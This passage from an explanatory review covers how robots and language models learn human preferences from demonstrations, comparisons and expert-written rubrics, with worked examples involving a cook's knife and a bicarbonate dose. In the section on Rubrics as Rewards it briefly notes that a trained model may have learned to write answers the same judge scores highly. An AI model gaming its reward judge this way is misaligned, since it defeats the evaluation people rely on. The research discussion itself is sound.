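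How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who pursued or ignored each feature and recorded how much it varied in each case. The system compares the real demonstrations with these records. A language model also identifies features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task. If a relevant feature varies as if the demonstrator had ignored it, the system treats it as poorly taught. Like entropy, this test misses a mistake that the cook repeats exactly, because the feature varies little and so looks well taught.

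The robot then names the poorly taught feature and asks for more demonstrations that address it. In a study with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm carrying a mug, these requests raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021, where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set. Demonstrations given without guidance from the robot lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016.

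Most of this difference came from how the system used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the system treated the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature. Without this adjustment, the new demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When all three conditions used the adjustment, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce the participants' workload. They had to physically guide the arm in every condition, and asking them to repeat a difficult demonstration didn't make it easier.

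### Editing the prior

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use comparisons to fill gaps in the demonstrations. The standard approach, as in DemPref, turns the demonstrations into a prior and then selects comparisons by information gain. If the demonstrations neglected people, the prior is misleading about people, and the system uses its early questions to correct it. Merker and colleagues avoid this by editing the prior before asking any questions.

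The system first summarises its belief after the demonstrations as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, and builds a new prior:

P(w | sorting) ∝ exp(−½ (w − m)ᵀ Λ (w − m))

m = (μ_well, 0, 0)

Λ = block-diagonal(Σ_well⁻¹, 0, diag(λ))

Here m is the mean and Λ is the precision matrix. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a high value means the system is confident about a weight, and zero means it treats all values of the weight as equally plausible. The entries of m and the blocks of Λ list the well-taught features first, then the poorly taught ones, then the irrelevant ones. The system keeps its belief about well-taught features, discards its belief about poorly taught ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero.

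To set the strength of that pull, the researchers ask a language model ten times whether each feature matters. If most of the answers are "no", they class the feature as irrelevant and set its λ to the share of "no" answers multiplied by the median precision of the well-taught features. The table applies this to the knife, using invented figures and assuming no correlations between the weights.

| Feature | Sorted as | Mean and standard deviation after demonstrations | New mean | New precision |
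|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from stove | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 | 100 |
| Blade pointing away | Well taught | 0.5 ± 0.125 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Distance from person | Poorly taught | −0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from sponge | Irrelevant, 10 votes of 10 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0 | 82 |
| Distance from banana | Irrelevant, 10 votes of 10 | −0.1 ± 0.1 | 0 | 82 |
| Distance from soup can | Irrelevant, 7 votes of 10 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 | 57 |

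From the demonstrations alone, the system is fairly confident that the cook likes the knife to be near people. The new prior removes that belief. The weight vector can have a length of at most 1, and the weights for the stove and blade already account for much of that, so the weight for the person can be anywhere between about −0.62 and +0.62.

Questions about the person then have higher information gain, so the existing selection rule will choose them. With β at 1, a pair of trips that differ by 4 only in distance from the stove has an information gain of about 0.009 bits, because the system can already predict the answer about as well as the noise in the cook's answers allows. If the trips instead differ by 4 only in distance from the person, the gain is about 0.25 bits. Under the unedited prior, it would have been about 0.024 bits, because the system was confident in the wrong weight.

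The system can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. When it interprets the answer, it sets β to zero for every other feature, so a pair that doesn't differ on the named feature has no information gain.

### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues tested the method in the kitchen with the stove and in a second scene where the arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 cases across both scenes. They then selected the 20 test trajectories with the highest learned reward and measured their true reward.

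Averaged over all cases, the edited prior did 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. Its largest lead was 30.8%, after four questions in the kitchen, when the demonstrations had accounted for neither the distance from the person nor the direction of the blade. The edited prior therefore helps most when the expert has time to answer only a few questions.

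Further comparisons suggest that much of the gain came from discarding the misleading belief about neglected features, because pulling only the irrelevant weights towards zero helped, but less than the full method. A version that kept the original belief but selected questions specifically about the neglected features also learned more slowly than the full method, so better questions alone didn't make up for a bad prior. Summarising the belief as a normal distribution without the edits gave worse results than the standard method, but the edits more than made up for this loss.

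A real robot arm also carried a knife past a stove and a cat, using reward functions learned offline. When the expert had neglected the cat in the demonstrations, the arm brought the knife substantially closer to it with the standard method than with the edited prior. When the expert had neglected the direction of the blade, the methods led to similar behavior. The available trips varied widely in blade direction, so almost any method could find useful comparisons about it.

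### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

The user study varied whether the system used the edited prior and whether it named the neglected feature, which gave four conditions. Each of the 12 participants tried all four. In each condition, they answered ten comparisons on each of two tasks. The neglected feature was distance from the laptop in one task and distance from the person in the other.

The edited prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions. Neither alone was significantly better than the other, and together they improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn when they had explanations,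 and they didn't rank any condition significantly above the others.

The researchers told the participants the four objectives in advance: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop, and away from the person. The study therefore measured how well people could apply given objectives, not whether the method can discover what an expert wants. A program had supplied the faulty demonstrations. The system also received the true sorting of the features instead of working it out, so the results show how well the method works with people when the diagnosis is correct.

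Comparisons were physically much easier than demonstrations. The average physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 in the conditions with explanations, compared with 31.7 for participants who had guided the arm in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 compared with 24.2, but this difference was not significant.

### When the sorting is wrong

If the system wrongly classes a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discards good information. In the knife example, the mean weight for distance from the stove would drop from 0.6 to 0, and the robot would at first choose trips as if the stove did not matter. The cook would then have to answer questions about something the demonstrations had already taught. Merker and colleagues saw this in the coffee scene, where the method sometimes started well below a version that was given the correct classes and caught up only after enough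 comparisons.

The opposite mistake could be harder to correct. If the system classes a neglected feature as well taught, it keeps the misleading belief and has little reason to ask about it. Classing a relevant feature as irrelevant has a similar effect. Suppose the soup can's true weight is 0.5, but all ten of the language model's votes are for "irrelevant". With a precision of 82, a weight of 0.5 starts out about 28,000 times less probable than a weight of 0. If two trips differ only by 4 in their distance from the can, the cook would have to pick the more distant one nineteen times in a row to make the two weights equally probable. If only six of the ten votes had been for "irrelevant", the cook would still have to pick it eleven times in a row. Even a six-to-four vote therefore pulls the weight strongly toward 0, so an expert should check the list of irrelevant features before the questions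 begin.

### When directed attention stops helping

In the simulations, explanations worked well at first, but when the demonstrations neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. If the cook answers based only on distance from the person, the answer does not show how much distance from the stove the cook would give up for it.

Suppose the cook follows the instruction and always picks the trip that stays farther from the person. These answers keep favouring a larger weight for that distance. If that weight grows to 0.9, the limit on the length of the weight vector forces the stove's weight down from 0.6 to about 0.33 and the blade's from 0.5 to about 0.28. The robot then stays well away from people but may pass too close to the stove. With two neglected features the problem was smaller, probably because the answers still showed how those two trade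 off.

In every simulated setting, explanations combined with the standard prior levelled off below the standard method without explanations, but the combination helped real participants. This is probably because the simulated person could weigh every feature at once, while real people find this hard and benefit from having less to consider. Some participants still objected to the narrow focus. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention once the neglected feature becomes clearer, but leave open when to do so and whether changing the instructions midway would confuse people.

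### Turning an expert's words into features and questions

Language models can also convert an expert's own description into a prior. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, use the example of a route planner whose user types in what they want from a route. The reward is a weighted sum of concepts such as speed, safety and scenery. A language model reads the request and a list of known concepts, and proposes weights. The system then combines this reading with the user's comparisons:

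P(w | choices, text) ∝ P(choices | w) × P(w | text)

Mahmud and colleagues describe different ways to obtain P(w | text). In one, the language model generates several sets of weights, and the probability of any other set falls with its average distance from them. In another, the model gives a range for each weight, and values outside the range get a probability of zero. Suppose the cook writes "mostly keep it away from people" and the model gives the stove a range of 0.1 to 0.3. If the true weight is 0.6, comparisons could never recover it. A bell curve would avoid this problem because it gives every value some probability.

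MAPLE also uses the language model to avoid questions the person can't answer. The system ranks possible comparisons by uncertainty, and the model checks them in order until it finds one that seems answerable, based on what the person has said about earlier questions. Suppose the person can answer half of all questions, and the model correctly identifies 80% of the answerable ones and 80% of the unanswerable ones. Checking up to ten questions would then raise the share of questions asked that the person can answer from 50% to about 80%, according to Mahmud and colleagues' formula.

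This filter matters because the uncertainty score, like volume removal, is highest for two identical trips. The score is the average of 1 − max[P(A | w), P(B | w)] over the candidate weights. Mahmud and colleagues tested MAPLE in a grid world and on route planning with real map data. They report that it sped up learning and made questions easier for people to answer.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to define the features when nobody has yet done so. Its system, OPEN, recommends news articles. GPT-4 proposes ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. Each feature's weight gets a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, which is wider for more important features. Under this prior, an important feature may have a large effect, but the reader is equally likely to like or dislike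 it.

Each question then compares two imaginary articles with two features each, which allows 990 comparisons. The system picks the one with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with an example article for each option. The answer updates the weights through the Bradley-Terry model, with the probabilities computed by Bayes' rule rather than by GPT-4.

About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. OPEN's predictions of these choices improved more, or sooner, than those of systems in which GPT-4 chose the questions itself. One of those systems used the method from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), which elicits preferences through free-form questions and answers. Some participants found its questions repetitive, and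 one felt that the chatbot had its own "agenda".

The wording of the questions also mattered, as predictions were significantly worse when participants saw the feature values and had to interpret them on their own. The features stayed fixed throughout the conversation, so if GPT-4 had left out one that mattered to a reader, no later question could have introduced it. Handa and colleagues also tested only news recommendations, where each person is the authority on their own taste, and not a specialist task.

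People also ranked the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices of articles poorly, while the weights learned from their comparisons did better. A cook's ranking of the features may therefore be a poor substitute for comparisons.

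## Can experts write down scoring criteria instead of making comparisons?

Experts can describe their preferences more specifically by writing a rubric, like those teachers use to mark essays, than by ranking features. Unlike a reason given for a single choice, a criterion in a rubric can be used to score any number of answers. Most research on rubrics as rewards concerns language models, because a second language model can check a written answer against a criterion written in plain words.

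### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a language model is learning to advise kitchen staff, and the question is how to carry a knife across a busy kitchen. Training with a rubric works as follows:

1. A cook writes criteria for judging answers and gives each one points. Mistakes get negative points.
2. The model writes several answers to the question.
3. A judge, which is another language model, reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met.
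4. The system combines the marks into a reward.
5. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The process then returns to step 2.

Only the first step needs the cook. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for combining the marks:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive points)

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A result below 0 counts as 0. The formula uses the weighted sum from the robot example, with features that can only be 0 or 1. A rubric supplies both the features and their weights, though usually for just one question.

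| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to point the blade at the floor | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to warn people nearby | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says to keep the plastic handle away from the stove | 2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests tucking the knife under an arm | −4 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 7 | 4 |

The positive points add up to 10, so answer A gets a reward of 0.7 and answer B gets 0.4. Without the penalty, B would have 8 points to A's 7, so B wins if the penalty is smaller than 1 point and ties if it is exactly 1. Two cooks who set the penalty at −4 and −0.5 agree that tucking a knife under an arm is a mistake, but their rubrics train the model toward different answers.

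### Why marks are more informative than a choice

The marks in the table imply that A is better than B, but the marks can't be worked out from the fact that A is better. With four criteria, each answer has 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of marks, so two answers have 256 combinations. A has the higher total in 117 of them. Someone who learns only that the cook prefers A can't tell which of those 117 is correct, or even whether A avoided the mistake with the arm.

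Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about training data in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A comparison combines all the criteria into one judgment, while separate marks show which criteria an answer met. Those marks can still be added up to compare two answers.

The judge supplies the extra detail, so that detail is useful only if the judge applies each criterion as the expert meant it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as their reference judge and checked 600 of its marks by hand. Weighting the criteria by importance, they agreed with about 91% of the marks. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity, rather than hard facts or explicit constraints.

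They also found that a much smaller model can do the marking. When a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote "yes" or "no", its marks matched GPT-4o's poorly. When a simple classifier read the model's internal activity instead, a measure of agreement with GPT-4o rose from 0.44 to 0.84. A language model trained on the classifier's marks reached a rubric score of 0.643 on science questions, compared with 0.594 for one trained with a larger judge that wrote out its verdicts and took 10.7 times as long. The classifier was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the small judge could also have learned GPT-4o's mistakes.

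### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, uses expert criteria on a large scale. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations about health, or nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, communication and awareness of the patient's context, and a judge model marks each one as met or not met.

Physicians don't always agree about whether an answer meets a criterion. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two physicians marked the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6%. After correcting for chance, that is about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Their scores for a whole case differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. The gap between answers A and B was 0.3, so a disagreement of this size could nearly erase it. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two much larger groups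 of physicians on 82,500 marks for answers in Chinese, and describes their agreement as "substantial but non-uniform".

HealthBench was created to test models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used similar criteria to train them. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Few expert-written rubrics existed for such questions, so language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each one. In place of expert guidance, the models used a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model.

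One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 units but recommends giving only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units, and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial. Three criteria worth fewer points cover the working, the patient's data and the meaning of a test result. The rubric deducts 1 point for recommending the full dose without mentioning the risk.

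Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, and compared two ways of using a rubric. In one, the judge marked each criterion and the system added the points. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall. Compared with rating answers without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These percentages are relative, so the gains in percentage points are smaller.

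The science result is easier to trust than the HealthBench result because it comes from a multiple-choice test with an answer key. The same judge model supplied the rewards during training and scored the HealthBench answers afterwards, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly.

Generic criteria worked less well. Gunjal and colleagues tried the same four for every question, such as whether the answer was correct and whether it was concise. They attribute the weaker results to generic criteria missing the requirements and common mistakes specific to each question. For example, "contains correct information" covers the bicarbonate dose, but it doesn't include the right dose, which the judge would need to apply it.

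### A good answer can stand in for criteria

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the value of criteria from the value of a reference answer. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing besides the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
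| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone raised the score almost as much as criteria alone, and using both raised it further. Criteria written by physicians did no better than criteria a model derived from a reference answer. This is surprising because physicians also wrote the test criteria, which should have favoured training on physician-written criteria.

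The difference between 34.8% and 35.9% is probably too small to matter, since Gunjal and colleagues elsewhere report 37.2% for what appears to be nearly the same set-up as the one that scored 35.9%. But the result suggests that a physician could contribute by writing or approving a good answer and letting a model turn it into criteria. The model would still depend on that answer, because criteria written without a reference answer led to a score almost 4 points lower.

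The experiment shows that rubrics are useful, but not how many comparisons a rubric replaces, because the researchers didn't include a group of physicians who compared answers instead of writing criteria.

### A thousand tasks from paid experts

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) argues that human experts should write the criteria themselves. All four researchers work for Surge AI, which sells human-written training data and so benefits if the argument is right.

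Their training set contains 1,000 tasks that resemble professional work, such as planning a schedule around many restrictions. Each task has between 10 and 40 criteria, with a median of 19. One expert drafted each task and a reference answer, the criteria were derived from that answer, and a second expert reviewed the result. A senior reviewer settled disagreements.

Before writing criteria, the experts read several models' answers and restated what the user wanted. Mehta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help improving their Spanish while summarising a Spanish article on economics. A literal reading of the request would justify a list of beginners' vocabulary, and a rubric based on that reading would train the model to produce one.

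The experts also tested each criterion they wrote by marking an answer by hand and checking that the judge gave the same mark. They then edited the answer so that its mark should change, and checked that the judge's mark did change. This exposed a problem with a criterion that a poem should avoid alliteration. The judge counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the expert had to explain that the criterion meant repeated stressed consonants. A human marker would probably have understood the original wording.

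Mehta and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 of the tasks. On the remaining tasks, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times larger, without this training, met 73.9%. On AdvancedIF, an instruction-following test that Meta had built with different experts, the share of tasks the small model completed rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. It also gained 10.1 percentage points on another test, MultiChallenge.

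These gains on tests by other organisations are good evidence that the model learned something general, but weaker evidence that the experts were responsible, because the researchers did not train a model on the same tasks with criteria written by a language model. Instead, they compare their result with earlier work that gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF with synthetic criteria. That work used a different base model and training process, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled". Their own result also comes from a single training run.

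Support from elsewhere is limited. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 AdvancedIF tasks, averaging about seven expert-approved criteria each. Training raised the average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers chose the best of ten versions of the model using the same 81 test tasks that produced these scores, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks.

### Deriving criteria from seventy comparisons

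The process can also run in reverse, starting with comparisons and ending with criteria. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, developed a method for this, known as Auto-Rubric, at Alibaba and Ant Group. It has four stages:

1. A language model looks at a pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes criteria that could explain the choice.
2. A judge applies the criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.
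3. The system collects the criteria from many pairs and keeps a set that differ as much as possible in meaning. It stops when further comparisons add little that is new.
4. The model arranges the remaining criteria under a few broad headings.

With one set of human choices about general conversations, the process stopped after 70 comparisons and produced about 60 criteria under five headings. The researchers gave these criteria to Qwen3-8B, a language model, to judge new pairs of answers. Its accuracy on RewardBench2, a test of how well a judge identifies the better answer, rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model of the same size and family trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%.

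Xie, Huang and colleagues describe this as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data. That figure is a misleading measure of how much can be learned from 70 comparisons, because 70 two-way choices carry at most 70 bits of information, barely more than one bit for each of the 60 criteria. Most of the content of the criteria must therefore come from the language model, and the choices help select among its suggestions. The judge was also right about 74% of the time before it saw any criteria.

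The comparison with trained reward models also depends on which reward model is chosen. Another version of Skywork-Reward-V2, built on a different model of similar size, scored 86.5% on RewardBench2. It averaged 90.9% across four tests, compared with 84.6% for Qwen3-8B with the derived criteria. An earlier method for extracting principles from choices averaged 84.5% with Qwen3-8B as the judge, so the new procedure raised that average by only 0.1 percentage points. The gain was larger for two larger judges.

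### What the expert then adds

A language model can produce 60 useful criteria from 70 ordinary choices, but one reason to pay a specialist to write them is that those choices concerned general conversation. Xie, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that criteria derived from such data may miss the nuances of specialised fields. "Is clear and well organised" helps with most questions, but a clear answer can still recommend an unsafe first dose, such as 780 units of bicarbonate.

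Direct comparisons of human and model criteria give mixed results. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models given no examples rarely reproduced the detailed, clinically grounded criteria in HealthBench. However, some of its measures count shared words, and two physicians could word the same requirement differently. Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which a judge was about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written criteria than with model-written ones. Yet in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, model-written criteria worked as well for training as physicians' criteria, probably because the model had a reference answer and could restate its medical knowledge as criteria instead of having to supply that knowledge itself.

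*AdaRubric* (2026) found that model-written criteria fell short of expert-written ones mainly in covering unusual situations. Five experts rated the completeness of criteria for 60 tasks in which software agents used websites and other tools. On a five-point scale, they gave model-written criteria 4.1, expert-written ones 4.5, and a fixed generic set 1.6. Experts, who know from doing the work that unusual situations arise, had included criteria for handling a CAPTCHA (the puzzle a website uses to block automated visitors) and for noticing a limit on the number of requests.

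When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria that penalised mistakes, their model's score did not change. They suggest that the penalties, which a language model had written, were too vague to be useful, because predicting which mistakes matter takes experience in the field. If so, an expert could add more by writing the −4 criterion in the knife example than by writing the +5 criterion, which a language model would probably have thought of.

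The gap is also getting smaller. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no human choices or criteria. It drafts several rubrics, tests them on example answers, adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. Its scores agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best competing generator's did. But this measure treats the experts' rubrics as the standard, so experts still have to write enough of them to check the generator in each new field.

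### Choosing the points

A points rubric can rank answers wrongly even when every criterion is sensible. Suppose one answer to the bicarbonate question uses the formula and the patient's data correctly, then recommends all 780 units at once, which is dangerous. It scores 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points. Another answer recommends 150 units over four hours with no explanation and scores 5, so it ranks below the dangerous one.

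For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these points with fixed weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a mistake. The dangerous answer then gets 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 and the safe one gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The criteria and answers are the same, but the order has changed because avoiding the mistake is now worth nearly as much as meeting an essential criterion.

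*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this problem compensation, because an answer can make up for a critical omission by meeting easier criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids it by setting the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. The expert then has to choose carefully which criteria to label essential, instead of how many points to give each one. The bicarbonate rubric labels both the formula and the dose essential, so the safe answer without the formula would also get zero.

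Exact points may matter less on average than these examples suggest. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, their model's HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Mehta and colleagues weighted all their criteria equally in the ComplexConstraints experiment and still saw large gains. But an average can hide rare errors, and rewarding an answer that recommends an overdose is serious even if it happens once in a thousand questions.

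Comparisons can help set the points. If the cook prefers A of the two knife answers, the penalty must be larger than 1, given the other three values. Each further choice limits the points in the same way.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of marks

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, do not add up points. They note that different marks can lead to the same total. In the knife example, an answer that only says to point the blade at the floor gets 5 points, and so does one that only mentions warning people and the stove. Points also reflect how important a criterion is, but not how well it separates good answers from bad ones. In their tests, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same mark for every answer in a group, so those criteria could not affect which answers had higher totals.

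Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of exams. It treats an answer as a student with an unknown level of ability and each criterion as an exam question:

P(answer meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Here z is the quality of the answer. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination aⱼ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a given point. A neural network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the text of the question and the criterion, and training updates its predictions as new marks come in. The system combines the marks with a bell-shaped prior for z and uses the most probable value of z as the reward.

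Suppose a rubric has two criteria, both with a = 1. The easier one has difficulty 0 and the harder one has difficulty 2. The prior for quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that meets only the easier criterion gets a reward of about 0.4, and an answer that meets only the harder one gets about 0.6. The two answers would have tied if the criteria were worth equal points.

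Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of questions, including sets on medicine and science. Their reward raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points more than a reward based on ordinary points did. With two other base models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence for better answers is modest. The gains with Qwen3.5-4B were largest on criteria that the untrained model often failed, ranging from 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points for most groups of medical and science criteria.

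The method also reduces marking by estimating how informative each mark would be before the judge makes it, much as a robot selects comparisons by information gain. With half the criteria marked, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the score from ordinary training with all of them marked. This saves computing time, but the expert still has to write the full rubric.

An expert may object that the new reward ignores how important they judged each criterion to be. Two criteria with the same difficulty and discrimination count equally, even if one concerns a fatal overdose and the other a helpful detail. The model also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. This assumption fails when criteria conflict, such as when one requires a thorough explanation and another requires a short one.

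### Criteria that overlap

Suppose the cook adds a fifth criterion to the knife rubric that gives 3 points for telling the trainee never to point the blade at anyone. Most answers that say to point the blade at the floor will also meet this criterion, so they now earn 8 points for the same advice instead of 5. The cook may have added the criterion for clarity, without meaning to make that advice worth more.

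Rubric Response Theory does not solve this problem, because it assumes that marks are independent of each other once the quality of an answer is known, and so counts a repeated criterion as new evidence. Repeated demonstrations with the same error mislead a robot in the same way. Yazdani and colleagues tested the independence assumption and found that quality explained between 73% and 85% of the dependence between pairs of marks. The rest was concentrated among criteria with similar wording.

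*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces reliance on any one criterion by randomly leaving some out during training. If three criteria repeat a requirement and the system drops each with 20% probability, it drops all three together less than 1% of the time. The method groups criteria with similar wording and drops the whole group at once, so the requirement is absent 20% of the time. When the group is kept, all its criteria still count for full points.

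Criteria can also depend on each other without repeating each other. For example, explaining why a first dose is only partial deserves little credit if the dose itself is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents these dependencies as a graph and adjusts each criterion's score according to the ones it depends on. A plain checklist scores the two separately, so an expert who wants to keep the simple sum would have to combine them into one criterion, such as "recommends about 150 units and explains why the first dose is only partial."

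## How far should each expert's answers be trusted?

Experts can apply the same written criteria differently. Two physicians who marked the same Japanese answers about health disagreed on about a quarter of the items, and a system that learned from both would have to decide how much weight to give each one's marks. When experts choose between behaviours instead, the reliability parameter β in the Bradley-Terry model determines how much each expert's choices count.

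In the earlier example of the stove candidate and the person candidate, trip A leads by 2 on distance from the stove, and trip B leads by 2 on distance from the person. The system starts from even odds between the two candidates, and someone chooses A.

| Reliability (β) of the person | Probability of the stove candidate after one choice of A | Choices of A in a row to reach 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Never |
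| 0.25 | 62% | 8 |
| 1 | 88% | 2 |
| 2 | 98% | 1 |

Each choice multiplies the odds of the candidate it supports by e to the power 2β, so β acts like the weight of a person's vote. Suppose a head cook with a β of 2 chooses A, and two trainees with a β of 0.25 choose B. The odds are then about 20 to 1 for the stove candidate. If the system assumes a β of 1 for everyone, the trainees outvote the head cook and the stove candidate's probability falls to 12%.

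### Too much trust is worse than too little

Suppose the system gives a trainee the head cook's β of 2. On pairs like this one, the trainee picks the wrong trip 38% of the time and makes two wrong choices in a row about one time in seven. After two such choices, the system favours the wrong candidate by about 3,000 to 1. It then estimates that another question would gain it little, and may stop asking. With the correct β, the odds would be only 2.7 to 1, and it would keep asking.

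The opposite mistake, trusting an expert too little, wastes time. If the system gives the head cook a β of 0.25, it needs eight answers to become as confident as it should have been after one, but it doesn't become confident in the wrong thing.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that a higher assumed β makes the system more confident after any answer. They also prove that when the answer is wrong, its probability under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

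They also claim, too strongly, that if a person never errs, the true reward fits the answers at least as well as any other, whatever β the system assumes. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for the stove and 0.8 for the person, and trip A scores 2 higher than trip B on distance from the stove but the trips are otherwise equal. A perfect judge picks A. At a β of 1, the true weights predict this choice with a probability of 77%, but a candidate that counts only the stove, with a weight of 1, predicts it with a probability of 88%, so the system moves towards the wrong candidate. A balanced set of pairs would correct the error.

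Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations on small grids of coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours. They compared a default β of 1, a β fitted to each simulated person, and the true β. When people were much less reliable than a β of 1 implies, using the default led to considerably worse behaviour, while the fitted value did about as well as the true one. Underestimating β did little harm, and they advise guessing low when there is no good estimate.

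### Measuring reliability

To fit β, the researchers gave each person a made-up reward function and asked for answers that followed it. Since that reward is known, the system can search for the β that makes the person's answers most probable. For each kind of feedback, they used four made-up rewards with five answers each, or 20 answers.

Suppose the better trip's reward is always higher by 1. An expert who is right 15 times out of 20 has a fitted β of ln(15/5), or about 1.1, and one who is right 19 times has a β of about 2.9. But for an expert who is right all 20 times, no finite β fits best. A system that set β to infinity would treat that expert as infallible, and a single later mistake would permanently rule out the true reward. One safeguard is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every expert's record, which gives the expert with 20 right answers a β of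 about 3.

People also make errors that the model doesn't describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who noticed only the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. Fitting β to demonstrations helped with the first two biases but not with optimism or pessimism, where the best-fitting β changed from one reward function to another. For that bias, a β measured on a made-up reward was therefore of little use for learning the real one. Even where fitting helped, a system that knew the exact bias often did much better.

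Seven people then gave both comparisons and demonstrations in the grid world, with deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but not what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request.

A low β affects demonstrations and comparisons differently, even if it is the same for both. A person giving a demonstration chooses among all the trips they could have taken. If they choose almost at random, they will probably pick one of the many trips that reveal little about the reward. In a comparison, the system can limit the choice to two informative trips. In the simulations, demonstrations were therefore more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, and less informative when they were unreliable.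 This result qualifies Bıyık and colleagues' advice to collect demonstrations first, which assumes that the system will collect both.

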